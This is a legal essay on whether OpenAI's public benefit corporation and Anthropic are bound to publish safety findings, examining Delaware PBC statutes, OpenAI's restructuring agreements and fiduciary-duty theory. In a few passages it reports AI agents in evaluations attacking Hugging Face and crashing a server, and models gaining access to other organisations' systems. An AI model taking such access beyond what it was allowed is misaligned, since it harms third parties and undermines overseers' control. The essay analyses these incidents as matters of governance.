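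The balancing requirement is more useful to directors who want to publish. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down a defensive plan that craigslist's founders had adopted to preserve its culture after their deaths. They ran the website largely as a community service, but craigslist was an ordinary corporation, and the court reasoned that directors who choose the for-profit form must promote the company's value for its stockholders. By contrast, directors of a PBC can release a paper that will cost the company money without having to pretend that it will be profitable in the long run. The difference is smaller in practice, because ordinary boards can usually argue that a decision will benefit stockholders in the long run, and judges seldom second-guess them.

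Section 365 also limits who can complain. A director owes no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's stated benefit is the long-term benefit of humanity, which everyone has an interest in, but that interest alone doesn't entitle anyone to sue its directors. The rule excludes the developers who would have learned from the paper, the businesses that depend on the filter and the researcher, unless they have some other ground, such as a contract. The directors still have to do the balancing, but they owe that duty to the corporation and its stockholders, so only investors can complain under the statute that the board neglected other people's interests.

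An investor who did sue would probably lose. A balancing decision satisfies a director's duties if it is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors who read the paper, heard from its author and decided that customers' confidence mattered more than publishing it would pass this test. Directors who refused without finding out what was in the paper might not, because their decision would not be informed. Owning shares alone does not give a director a conflict of interest, even if publishing the paper would lower the share price.

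The directors would also be unlikely to pay damages. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying for careless decisions, but not for disloyal ones or ones made in bad faith. Under a 2020 amendment, a failure to balance competing interests does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest or the company's certificate of incorporation says otherwise.

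Section 366 comes closest to requiring disclosure. At least every two years, a PBC must send its stockholders a statement of how it has promoted its public benefit. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it has adopted to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. A company's certificate or bylaws may require it to publish the statement, but the statute does not, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out.

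The board picks the standards for measuring progress, and those standards determine whether the researcher's failure rate belongs in the statement. It does if the board measures progress by how often the company's safeguards fail, but the board can leave it out if it measures progress by the number of people who use the product. Under either standard, the board cannot safely praise a filter it knows to be weak. In *Malone v. Brincat* (1998), Delaware's supreme court held that directors who knowingly give stockholders false information breach their duties even when they are not asking for a vote.

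Section 367 restricts lawsuits over how directors balance competing interests to stockholders who own at least 2% of the company's shares, alone or together. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough. The threshold is much higher at OpenAI than at Anthropic. Not For Private Gain (2026) put the OpenAI Foundation's holding at close to $200 billion in September. If that was still about 26% of the company, stockholders would have needed roughly $15 billion of OpenAI shares to sue. At Anthropic, which is now listed, a handful of long-serving employees could plausibly pool $2 million of stock. But they would be suing as stockholders over the board's balancing, not as researchers whose paper was rejected. They would still have to show that no sensible person would have approved the decision. If the paper never reached the board, there might be no decision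 to challenge.

### The restructuring agreements

OpenAI's directors have further obligations, which are easiest to understand by comparison with the company's earlier structure. From 2019 until October 2025, the nonprofit controlled a for-profit business whose operating agreement included a warning to investors that its duty to the mission and the principles of the Charter would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". That priority applied to all decisions, including those about research papers. Directors could still have argued that OpenAI needed revenue to pursue its mission, but they had no independent duty to weigh the investors' returns.

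OpenAI first proposed to replace its nonprofit-controlled structure with an ordinary PBC and a separate charity. After the attorneys general objected, it agreed to the commitments in the restructuring agreements. The coalition Not For Private Gain compared the result with the old structure and concluded that the mission still outranks profit in decisions on safety and security, but no longer does in others. It regretted that the mission had lost this priority in areas such as lobbying, where it might also conflict with profit. The main legal question for safety findings at OpenAI is whether the mission still outranks profit in decisions about publishing them.

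Under paragraph 4 of OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General, the PBC "will publish" the Charter, which describes the principles it "will use to execute the Mission". This could mean only that OpenAI must keep the Charter on its website, or also that it must use the principles. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) supports the broader reading, since it lists "the PBC using the principles" among the commitments that Delaware obtained. A lawyer in that office also described the Charter as a key concession, according to the Financial Times.

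If the broader reading is correct, either attorney general could object to a policy of withholding safety research, because the Charter commits OpenAI to the broad adoption of such research. But the attorneys general would have to bring the objection themselves. Not For Private Gain notes that the Charter's commitment to stop competing with a safer project that is close to success doesn't bind the company under corporate law, because it isn't in the PBC's certificate of incorporation. The Charter's passages on research aren't in the certificate either, so they don't bind the company under corporate law.

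Under paragraph 5, the directors of the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owe duties to the nonprofit, to the mission and to the nonprofit's "public beneficiaries". By contrast, under section 365 the PBC's directors owe no duty to the public. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the PBC's board, so the same person may owe the public a duty when acting for the Foundation but not when acting for the PBC. Paragraph 21 requires these directors to take annual training on the difference.

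A Foundation director who learned that the PBC was suppressing safety findings would have to ask whether this served the mission, and the Foundation could replace the PBC's directors if it did not. However, most of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, and it also holds a warrant, a right to additional shares, that pays out only if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A director could sincerely believe that protecting the share price would fund more medical research. Stockholders can also dismiss PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months, so a director who insisted on releasing bad news would depend on the stockholders as well as the Foundation to stay on the board.

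Under the mission-only rule in paragraph 8, the PBC's certificate must require its board to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests or any other interest, on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". Delaware's version is almost identical, but in its announcement the Delaware Department of Justice extends the rule to issues related to OpenAI's "technology" as well as the enterprise.

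Paragraphs 9 to 11 make the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee responsible for overseeing safety. The committee reviews the PBC's safety processes for developing and deploying models, has the right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security, and can require "mitigation measures", up to halting a release. Its chair cannot be a PBC director but can attend all the PBC board's meetings and receives whatever safety information that board receives. A paper that managers rejected without telling the board would not reach the chair in this way. The Foundation could still ask for it under paragraph 13, which entitles the nonprofit to the research and staff it reasonably needs, on terms that preserve the value of the company's intellectual property.

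The committee might even be able to order publication as a mitigation measure. A right to approve the PBC's actions is of little use when the PBC refuses to act, but a public warning about a weak filter could count as mitigation because it would let customers protect themselves. A full research paper is harder to classify as mitigation when a short notice would be enough.

Finally, paragraph 17 requires annual, "fully public" reports on the mission, which improve on section 366's statements. But their purpose is to demonstrate progress, and OpenAI could describe its progress honestly while leaving out most of its failures.

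### Whether refusing to publish is a safety decision

The mission-only rule supports the strongest legal argument for limiting what OpenAI may withhold:

1. A decision not to publish a safety finding is a decision on a safety and security issue.
2. On such issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission.
3. Protecting sales, the share price or the company's reputation is not the mission.
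4. So the directors may not refuse to publish a safety finding in order to protect any of these.

The second premise of this argument is in the PBC's certificate, so unlike the arguments from promising and reliance, it does not depend on how people understood a web page. The argument rules out certain reasons for refusing to publish but does not require the company to publish anything. A board could still hold back a paper it worried would help attackers. In the safeguard case, however, the managers' only reason is embarrassment. If a board had to ignore that, it would have nothing to weigh against the benefit to other developers.

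A director might dispute the third premise by arguing that she considered revenue only because it pays for OpenAI's mission, and not for the sake of the stockholders, whose interests the rule excludes. She would probably have to show that a particular loss threatened a particular part of OpenAI's work. Almost any commercial motive could be described as funding the mission, so accepting the general argument would mean the rule excluded almost nothing, and judges generally avoid readings that leave a clause without effect.

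The first premise is easier to challenge. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security", as Not For Private Gain complained in both of its assessments. The committee's powers depend partly on a September 2024 board resolution and a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC, neither of which is public. The part of the resolution quoted in California's agreement concerns "model development and deployment". OpenAI could therefore argue that the rule covers what it builds and releases, while publishing a research paper is a communications matter, like issuing a press release.

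Paragraph 8 covers more than the committee's decisions. It refers to "issues related to" the enterprise and introduces those decisions with the word "including", so they are only examples. When a software company finds a flaw in its own product, its security staff normally decide when and how to tell users, because telling them is part of dealing with the flaw. OpenAI treats disclosure similarly in its Preparedness Framework, which contains both its rules for testing models and its commitment to release key results. A paper on whether a deployed filter works seems to fall well within paragraph 8. A paper on AI's effect on wages, like some of those that OpenAI's economists reportedly struggled to publish, would probably fall outside it.

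Even if the premise is correct, the mission-only rule applies to directors, who rarely see research papers. When a company refuses to publish a paper, the decision is usually made by a research manager or a lawyer. The events that led to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 show how far down a company safety decisions can be made. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to one of its evaluations on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later. The advice and the resumption were both safety decisions, and nothing public shows that the board or its committee took part in either.

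Delaware law gives directors some responsibility for overseeing their company's operations. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a stockholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. By analogy, an AI developer's board should have a way of learning when the company's safeguards fail. But this duty doesn't require informing the public, so a company could satisfy it by sending a researcher's paper to the directors and never publishing it.

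A better way around the difficulty is to challenge the policy rather than the single refusal. The PBC's board could hardly avoid responsibility for the rules on prepublication review if it had approved them. If those rules let managers reject safety papers on commercial grounds, the directors would have allowed managers to consider, on the board's behalf, interests that the directors themselves are not allowed to consider. The mission-only argument is strongest in this form, though it needs evidence that the board approved the policy or at least knew of it.

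The rule itself may also be invalid. Section 365 requires a PBC's board to balance stockholders' interests with the others and has no exception for safety. The restructuring agreements rely on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which allows a certificate of incorporation to change how a board manages a company. But under section 361, the special rules for PBCs prevail where they differ from the general ones. Stockholders who lost money because OpenAI published bad news might argue that the directors broke the law by ignoring their interests. The directors could reply that the certificate settles in advance how to balance those interests on safety, and that the stockholders knew this when they bought their shares. The directors' argument seems stronger, but no court has ruled on the point.

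### Who can enforce the rules

The attorney general is the only other party to California's agreement, and paragraph 24 lets him take OpenAI to court over it. In paragraph 28 he states that he is "expressly and solely relying" on OpenAI's information and undertakings, and reserves all his rights. Recruits and donors have to prove that they relied on what OpenAI told them, but his reliance is already recorded in a document OpenAI signed. If the undertakings proved false, he could argue that he was free to object to the restructuring after all. He would be very unlikely to do that over one rejected paper, but he might over a general practice of suppressing safety findings.

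Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement explaining why she did not object, rather than signing a contract. Her authority comes from state law, under which she represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits. Her office said that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". She therefore legally represents any member of the public who believes OpenAI is neglecting its mission, but that person cannot instruct her.

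Others can only petition Bonta. In an appeal published by the Economic Security Project, Teri Olle, whose organisation belongs to the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, asked him to "revisit his agreement", citing OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public and evidence from the Musk trial. Bonta does not have to answer such appeals. He may also have reasons unrelated to the mission to be lenient with OpenAI, since the agreement opens with several clauses about the jobs and tax revenue the company brings to California.

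Stockholders might be able to enforce the mission-only rule themselves, because it is in the PBC's certificate and directors must obey the certificate. The 2% threshold in section 367 applies only to suits over balancing, so a smaller stockholder could argue that it does not apply to her. An employee who owns shares and cares about publication would be the most likely to sue. Most other stockholders would have little reason to pay for a suit that would make the company give their interests less weight.

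### The first year of compliance

When the restructuring went through, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) described the concessions as ensuring that OpenAI would prioritise safety. The best public record of what followed comes from OpenAI's critics, who have gone through the agreements line by line. OpenAI has met several of the requirements that outsiders can easily check: its headquarters are still in San Francisco, the Charter is still on its website, and the Foundation still appoints the PBC's directors.

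It also met the deadline in paragraph 14, which gave the nonprofit a year to find a second director who does not sit on the PBC's board. *OpenAI Report Card* records that the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, and calls this the bare minimum. The appointment does only meet the required number, but it matters for safety findings because Christiano can judge a technical paper without relying on the company's summary.

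Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays to two models and that its questions had held up others. He said the company had not pushed back. His testimony is good evidence that the committee can do more than approve what it receives, but it does not show that the committee has ever reviewed a decision about publishing.

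Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI's compliance with the mission-only rule as potentially inadequate because of the Hugging Face attack. The attack shows that OpenAI made bad safety decisions, but people who care only about the mission can make them too. To show a breach, the critics would need evidence that directors had considered money. In his November 2026 lawsuit, the California Attorney General makes the related allegation that OpenAI's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, but his claims do not require him to prove what any director was thinking.

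The coalition also found no sign that the committee has its own staff. *OpenAI Report Card* treats the agreement as requiring the Foundation to provide them, which goes further than the text. Paragraph 13 requires the PBC to supply the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board decides any disagreement between the two. If the committee lacks staff, either the Foundation has not asked for them or the PBC has not complied, and in both cases the committee is less likely to read a researcher's paper.

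The annual report is the requirement most relevant to publication. According to the coalition Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not released one by September 2026. The coalition expected the first soon because the restructuring had closed the previous October, but there was still no public sign of it in early December. OpenAI could argue that "at least annually" gives it until the end of the calendar year, since the agreement sets no date. The coalition asked for the report to explain how the company interprets "safety and security", when the committee has used its powers, and how it hears about incidents. It did not ask how many safety papers the company had refused to publish, though that number would be better evidence of candour than most of what it requested.

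Bonta's experience suggests that even an official with a signed agreement may struggle to obtain findings. In paragraph 18, OpenAI promises him quarterly meetings with senior PBC staff and "timely information" about its operations. He still opened an investigation in September 2026 and, as Xinhua reported, served a subpoena on September 30. He alleges in his complaint that OpenAI then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with his office and would continue to. A court may decide which account is accurate, but the agreement evidently did not make the subpoena unnecessary.

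### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general could demand commitments from it, and its board follows the ordinary balancing rule. A director who voted to withhold a safety finding because it would hurt sales would be weighing a factor that the statute requires her to consider. The company's main safeguard against giving sales too much weight is the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

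The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect directors but gives it no meaningful financial return. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees also receive advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company, and they choose their own successors. None of these powers lets them overrule a manager or order the company to publish a paper. They influence publication by choosing directors who value openness, and perhaps by asking difficult questions.

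Under Delaware law, directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders, whoever elected them. A director chosen by the Trust must therefore balance the same three interests as the other directors. The trustees can prefer a candidate who will give safety more weight, but they cannot instruct her once she is in office.

The trustees also can't be sure of a majority, because the founders can probably block the Trust's nominee for the seventh seat. This would matter only if the trustees and founders disagreed about openness, but people want a trust for just that case, when the founders would rather keep something quiet.

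The public has even less standing here than at OpenAI, because the Trust has no named beneficiaries who could sue. Morley and colleagues explain that the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Under the design they described in 2023, a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could also change or remove the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. They present this as a failsafe in case the experiment goes wrong, which is reasonable for an untested arrangement. But it would also let stockholders overrule trustees who are supposed to disregard stockholders' financial interests.

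### Critics and defenders of the structures

Given the rules described above, Lévesque's conclusion that financial interest prevails whatever a developer's legal form is plausible. Legal form changes who sits on the board, but at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind alike, the people who would lose from a finding's release are close to the decision, while those harmed if it stays hidden are outside the company and mostly unable to sue.

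Her conclusion is hard to test for publishing, because nobody outside the companies can count the papers they refuse to release. What they do release doesn't clearly support or contradict it. Not For Private Gain cites Anthropic's plainly unwelcome account, published in July 2026, of three incidents in which its models had gained access to other organisations' systems during tests. But Meta, an ordinary corporation with no public-benefit mission in its charter, has also confirmed an incident of this kind, so a company does not need a special structure to make such an admission.

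Defenders can point out that these structures had a more modest purpose than forcing disclosure. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) argued that the nonprofit would stay in control while gaining the money and technology to support programmes for many communities. Morley and colleagues argue for Anthropic's Trust as a way to give people with no financial stake some power over the board. A director who wants to publish an embarrassing result is safer at either company than at an ordinary corporation, because her duties plainly allow it. At OpenAI, she can also tell her colleagues that they are not permitted to discuss the share price. Such arguments can settle a board's decision even if they would never be heard in court.

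This defence is sound, but it helps only if someone on the board wants to publish, because the statute protects directors who are willing to publish and puts little pressure on those who are not. OpenAI's mission-only rule is the exception, and its value depends on two attorneys general and on a definition that the company has not released.

A company can also give up its benefit status. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI, founded as a benefit corporation under Nevada law, had done so by May 2024. Since 2020, a Delaware PBC has needed the approval of only a simple majority of its voting shares to give up its status. OpenAI would find it harder because, under paragraphs 7 and 19, the Foundation must approve in writing any change to the PBC's stated mission and must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before approving it.

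## The argument that the companies act as fiduciaries for humanity

OpenAI writes in its Charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary, such as a trustee, a lawyer or a child's guardian, holds power that she must use on another person's behalf. Courts expect more of fiduciaries than of people who simply do business with each other. If OpenAI is a fiduciary for humanity, it may have a duty to tell the public things that an ordinary company could keep to itself.

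OpenAI could have meant the sentence as a statement of law. In 2018 it was still entirely a nonprofit, so its directors had to serve a charitable purpose rather than any owner. It could also have meant that its loyalty to humanity came before its loyalty to employees and future investors. Or it could have meant very little, which was the view of a Reddit user whom Latsonas quotes as calling it "typical corporate bs".

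The next sentence of the Charter supports the ranking. In it, OpenAI says it expects to need substantial resources but will always act to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that "could compromise broad benefit". According to Latsonas, Sam Altman told an interviewer in 2017 that OpenAI wanted to be accountable only to "humanity as a whole". In its 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI said it began with a conversation about developing AGI for humanity rather than for private profit.

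The sentence is now only partly accurate as a statement of law. The restructuring agreements recognise the Foundation directors' duties to the public, but they require the PBC's directors to put the mission first only on safety and security issues. Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* notes that OpenAI left the sentence out of its 2026 principles. But the PBC has agreed to publish the Charter, so it still describes as its primary duty one that binds its own directors only on those issues.

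### Where fiduciary duties come from

Edelman, an Australian judge, argues in *The Role of Status in the Law of Obligations* (2013) that people become fiduciaries only through a voluntary undertaking. Someone gives an undertaking by what she says or does, whatever she privately intends. Courts then work out what she owes by asking what a reasonable person could expect of her. Her office or profession helps to answer this, because someone who agrees to act as a solicitor takes on a solicitor's usual duties. The label "fiduciary" helps very little. OpenAI did not become a fiduciary merely by using the word, and a company could be one without ever using it.

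The fiduciary argument avoids a problem with the promissory argument, which is that humanity never accepted any promise. Edelman notes that a trustee can have duties to a beneficiary who has never heard of the trust or has not yet been born.

Miller (2013), in *Justifying Fiduciary Duties*, instead defines a fiduciary as someone who exercises discretionary power over another person's significant practical interests, such as her health, property or legal rights. He uses "power" to mean authority, not mere strength or influence. An agent who signs a contract for a client is using her legal capacity to make contracts, which she has lent him. Because the capacity is hers, he may use it only for her. People usually confer such authority by consent, though the law confers it on parents. In rare cases, someone can acquire it just by undertaking to act for another person, as when a doctor treats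 an unconscious stranger.

The dispute is unresolved. In *Fiduciary duties and voluntary undertakings*, Conaglen (2013) rejects Edelman's thesis, arguing that another view explains the law better and that Edelman's has dangers. An argument about AI developers is therefore safer if it doesn't depend on a single theory. Edelman and Miller both quote a formula from a 1984 Australian case that combines undertaking and power, in which a fiduciary undertakes to act in another person's interests when exercising a power that will affect those interests.

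### Loyalty and candour

A fiduciary's main duty is loyalty. She must pursue the beneficiary's interests, avoid situations in which her own interests conflict with them, and make no secret profit from her position. If she breaks these rules, a court can take away what she gained.

Candour is the duty to tell the beneficiary what he needs to know, even if he has not asked. The classic American example is *Meinhard v Salmon*, decided by the New York Court of Appeals in 1928. Walter Salmon had taken a 20-year lease on the Hotel Bristol in Manhattan. Morton Meinhard paid half the cost of converting and running it in return for a share of the profits, and Salmon managed the building. Less than four months before the lease ended, the landlord offered Salmon a new one that also covered the neighbouring lots and could last 80 years. Salmon took it through his own company, and Meinhard found out only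 afterwards.

The court ruled four to three that Salmon should have told his partner about the offer, and gave Meinhard almost half the shares in the company that held the new lease. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that Salmon's exclusive control made his duty to disclose more obvious, since Meinhard had no other way to learn of the offer. Cardozo accepted that Salmon had very likely acted in good faith. He also refused to speculate about whether Meinhard would have gained anything from a warning.

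AI developers control their test results much as Salmon controlled the news of the lease. But Salmon had a written agreement with one investor, and he could have met his duty by writing to him privately.

Company directors owe their stockholders less candour than Salmon owed his partner. In *Malone v. Brincat* (1998), stockholders of Mercury Finance alleged that its directors had reported earnings of $120.7 million for 1996 when the true figure was $56.7 million. The Supreme Court of Delaware forbade such deception, but noted that the state's corporation statute requires directors to tell stockholders about the company's affairs only when asking them to act, for instance by voting. Even then, directors must weigh disclosure against the need to keep some information confidential. The legal scholar Dibadj calls the duty "painfully unclear" and the case law sparse.

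If humanity had only the rights of a Delaware stockholder, it could insist that AI developers tell the truth but could not demand to see an unpublished finding. In the many American states that have adopted the Uniform Trust Code, by contrast, a trustee must generally keep beneficiaries informed of the facts they need to protect their interests. The difference may exist partly because a stockholder who distrusts the directors can sell her shares, while a trust's beneficiary usually cannot leave. People who face risks from AI are in a position like the beneficiary's, because someone who has never used a model can still suffer if a criminal uses it to attack her hospital.

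### From undertaking and power to candour

The quasi-fiduciary argument can now take this form:

1. The company undertook to act for humanity.
2. It holds power over interests that people cannot protect for themselves.
3. Anyone who undertakes to act for others, and holds such power over them, owes them candour about risks to those interests.
4. Suppressing a safety finding is a failure of candour.
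5. So the company may not suppress its safety findings.

The evidence for an undertaking is strongest for the OpenAI Foundation, whose directors have legal duties to the public. It is weaker for OpenAI's PBC, which relies on a Charter written for a nonprofit. It is weakest for Anthropic, which has undertaken only to work for humanity's benefit. A company can work for people's benefit without acting on their behalf. A drug company makes medicines for the benefit of patients, but its sales staff are not the patients' representatives. Edelman's point about offices also counts against an undertaking by Anthropic. Under Delaware's statute, a PBC's directors owe the public no duty, so an informed reader of Anthropic's certificate would not expect an undertaking to act on humanity's behalf.

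The premise about power is true in the everyday sense, because outsiders cannot inspect a developer's unpublished tests and bear some of the risk if a safeguard fails. But it is false in Miller's sense, because nobody lent the developers any legal capacity. Developers are a poor match for the doctor with the unconscious stranger, though a defender might point out that both act without consent. The doctor did not cause the emergency and cannot consult her patient, whereas a developer creates some of the risks itself and could at least consult governments.

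This is why the argument is only *quasi*-fiduciary. Its defenders claim that AI developers should be candid for the same moral reason that trustees should: people who depend on someone's decisions, and have been told that she is acting for them, should be able to learn how those decisions endanger them. The defenders need not claim that a court would treat OpenAI as humanity's trustee.

Even if all its premises are true, the argument supports a duty to share significant findings about risk, but not all safety research. Trustees do not have to report every detail of their work, so a developer acting as a trustee could stay silent about a minor experiment that no one needs to know about.

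### Whether humanity can be a beneficiary

Humanity cannot instruct, dismiss or sue an AI company the way an ordinary client can her lawyer. Miller and Gold (2015) argue in *Fiduciary Governance* that fiduciaries do not always need a client. They distinguish service mandates, under which a fiduciary acts for particular people, from governance mandates, under which she pursues an abstract purpose. Their clearest example of a governance mandate is the charitable trust. The King's School in Canterbury, which they cite as the oldest such trust in England, dates from the sixth century. Its trustees have served an educational purpose through generations of pupils, none of whom had a personal claim to benefit from the trust.

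A lawyer might make sense of a duty to humanity by comparing it to a charitable trust. Such a trust does not need identifiable beneficiaries, as a private trust for the benefit of people does. Its public purpose must be reasonably clear, and a public official can enforce it. On this view, OpenAI's duty would be to its mission, and "humanity" would describe whom the mission is meant to help.

However, this makes the premise about candour harder to defend. A purpose cannot be informed, so a fiduciary who serves one would naturally report to those who supervise her, such as an attorney general. Members of the public whom the purpose might benefit would have no claim to hear from her. A defender could answer that the purpose may require openness, since a public health charity that hid an outbreak would be failing at its own work. That is a good answer, but it repeats the earlier claim that sharing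 findings is part of the mission, which does not depend on the fiduciary analogy.

Some of OpenAI's critics describe the public as beneficiaries in the fuller sense. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* said that giving up nonprofit control would violate a "special fiduciary duty" to the nonprofit's beneficiaries, whom it identified as the public. That wording supports candour better, but it raises the problem that people want different things. A patient waiting for a new drug may want faster AI research, while a worker whose job is at risk may want it to slow down.

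Trust law handles such conflicts through a duty of impartiality, which Licht (2019), in *Stakeholder Impartiality*, proposes extending to company directors. Courts have applied this duty to pension fund trustees, who face unavoidable conflicts between groups of members. The trustees must consider each group's interests fairly, but do not have to treat the groups equally. Licht calls the resulting regime "light though not hollow". An example of Edelman's shows how light such duties can be. A trustee carefully considers three possible recipients and gives all the money to one of them, who turns out to be a gambler and loses it. The trustee may well not be liable.

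A duty this light could not determine how fast a developer should build AI. It is more useful for safety findings, because people's interests conflict less over them. Nearly everyone is better off if the public learns that a common type of filter fails. The main exceptions are people who would exploit the weakness and people who own shares in the company. A fiduciary for humanity would have no reason to help the exploiters, and it could not claim to be impartial if it gave shareholders' profits much weight against everyone else's safety.

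### Whether a duty to everyone constrains anyone

Latsonas wonders whether OpenAI's duty to humanity is a legal obligation or a moral position that it can revise at will. He compares the company to an imaginary friend, Ben, who lectures everyone for years about the harm done by eating meat, then orders a steak and explains that he can do just as much good with a few other changes to his life. Ben may be sincere, but his friends will suspect that his commitment was never as strict as it sounded. Latsonas takes his title from Cardozo's opinion in *Meinhard*, which demanded of fiduciaries "the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive", meaning strict and exact honour. He finds it hard to see how a duty as broad as OpenAI's could be strict about anything.

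In 1932 the law professor Adolf Berle warned against releasing company managers from their duty to stockholders before anyone had devised a clear and enforceable duty to someone else. Managers with a duty to everyone could defend almost any decision by pointing to someone who gained from it.

This is convincing about what a duty to humanity requires, but less so about what it forbids. Edelman suggests that a fiduciary undertakes both to consider the beneficiary's interests and to avoid acting for reasons outside the purpose of the duty. A trustee for all the inhabitants of a city might not know whether they would prefer a park or a library, but she knows that she may not spend the money on her own house. Similarly, a developer may not know how best to serve humanity but still know that sparing its managers embarrassment does not serve it.

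The rule against conflicts of interest also makes the negative side easier to apply. Under the promissory argument, an outsider has to show which reason led the company to refuse publication. A court applying fiduciary law often needs to know only whether the fiduciary had a personal stake in the decision. Salmon was held liable even though he had acted in good faith. If a manager's bonus or shares would lose value when a paper came out, she has a conflict whatever her reasons for refusing, and she should pass the decision to someone without one.

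OpenAI's Charter gives this rule some direct support, since it follows the sentence about humanity with a promise to minimise employees' conflicts of interest. But the Charter also mentions the need for substantial resources, and fiduciaries can be permitted to profit. Edelman notes that almost all commercial trustees are now paid. OpenAI can therefore argue that it always told humanity it would have a commercial side. That would excuse the company for making money, but it does not show that humanity agreed to let people with a financial stake decide what the public hears about risk.

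### Loyalty to the public and loyalty to stockholders

If a company owes loyalty to both humanity and its stockholders, it may have a conflict of interest like that of a lawyer representing both sides of a lawsuit. *Business Ethics and Stakeholder Analysis* (Goodpaster, 1991) describes this problem for companies in general. Under what Goodpaster calls the strategic approach, managers consider employees, customers and neighbours only because these groups can affect profits. He calls this "business without ethics". Under the multi-fiduciary approach, managers owe every affected group the loyalty they owe stockholders. He calls this "ethics without business", because investors invest on the understanding that managers will work for them. The paradox is that managers seem obliged to go beyond the strategic approach but not entitled to adopt the multi-fiduciary one.

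Goodpaster reserved the fiduciary duty for stockholders and gave everyone else the protection of ordinary morality. Investors cannot authorise a manager to do for them what they would have no right to do themselves. For example, a homeowner may not hide a rotten staircase from a buyer, so neither may his agent. In a later essay, *Human Dignity and the Common Good*, Goodpaster described the duty to stockholders as provisional and limited by obligations to others. On his view, AI developers would have to warn people about known dangers and refrain from misleading them, but they would not have to share their research.

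John Boatright, another philosopher of business, replied in 1994 that stockholders have no special moral claim to managers' loyalty. He argued that their claim rests on public policy. Legislators and judges may impose fiduciary duties to stockholders because they think companies serve society better that way, and they may change those duties if they come to think otherwise.

If Boatright is right, a duty to humanity does not wrong stockholders, especially those who bought shares after the company announced its mission. Delaware's legislators stopped short of creating such a duty for public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh the public's interests but owe it no loyalty. Boatright's reply therefore answers an objection to treating humanity as a beneficiary, but it isn't a reason to do so.

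A duty to put humanity first would sometimes conflict with the duty of Anthropic's directors to weigh stockholders' interests. At OpenAI, the mission-only rule already resolves much of this conflict for safety decisions.

### Telling the beneficiary and telling the world

A duty of candour does not usually require publication. A surgeon who discovers that an implant she fitted is defective must tell the patient but need not tell the public. Lawyers and doctors must also keep their clients' and patients' affairs secret. A company could therefore accept that it owes humanity candour and still deny that it has to publish anything.

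The reply is that a fiduciary for everyone can inform its beneficiaries only by telling the public. Professional confidentiality is a poor model for a developer's secrecy because it exists for the client's sake. A surgeon protects her patient by sharing news only with the patient, but a developer that keeps news about an AI safeguard secret withholds it from the people at risk.

A developer might instead tell governments, as a surgeon whose patient is a small child tells the parents. Governments have experts who can read a technical paper, and they can act on it in ways that individuals cannot. This would be a reasonable way to handle a finding that would help attackers, but as a general practice it has two weaknesses. No government represents humanity, so a developer that briefed only the US government would leave most of its supposed beneficiaries uninformed. Officials may also keep the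 finding secret for reasons of their own, and customers and other developers would then go on trusting a safeguard that the finding showed to be weak.

The need to inform everyone supports a public statement, but the statement could be short. People need to know that a safeguard fails, how often, and what they can do about it. Other developers also need to know the type of safeguard and the testing method, so that they can look for the same fault. Candour to the public supports telling developers this too, because their products endanger the same people. Candour does not require the company to publish under the researcher's name or in her words.

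### Information fiduciaries and fiduciary states

In 2016 Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, made one of two well-known attempts by scholars to extend fiduciary duties to new kinds of power. He argued that online companies such as Facebook and Google should count as information fiduciaries. They know a great deal about their users, who know little about the companies and cannot easily check what they do with personal data. The companies also invite users to trust them. Balkin concluded that they should owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though lighter ones than a doctor's, and should not use people's data against them.

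Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, criticised the proposal in 2019. They compared a company that depends on targeted advertising to a doctor who earns most of his income by helping other businesses sell things to his patients, and doubted that either could be loyal. They also pointed out that directors of Delaware corporations already owe loyalty to stockholders. They feared that the fiduciary label would make dominant companies look trustworthy and distract legislators from stronger measures, such as limiting the companies' size or banning some of their practices.

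Balkin answered that directors must obey the law even when it reduces profits, so a legal duty to users would take priority over stockholders' wishes. This works for his proposal, in which the law would impose the duty, but does not help a company that merely declares a duty to humanity on its website. OpenAI's directors can use Balkin's answer only so far as the mission-only rule in the company's certificate binds them.

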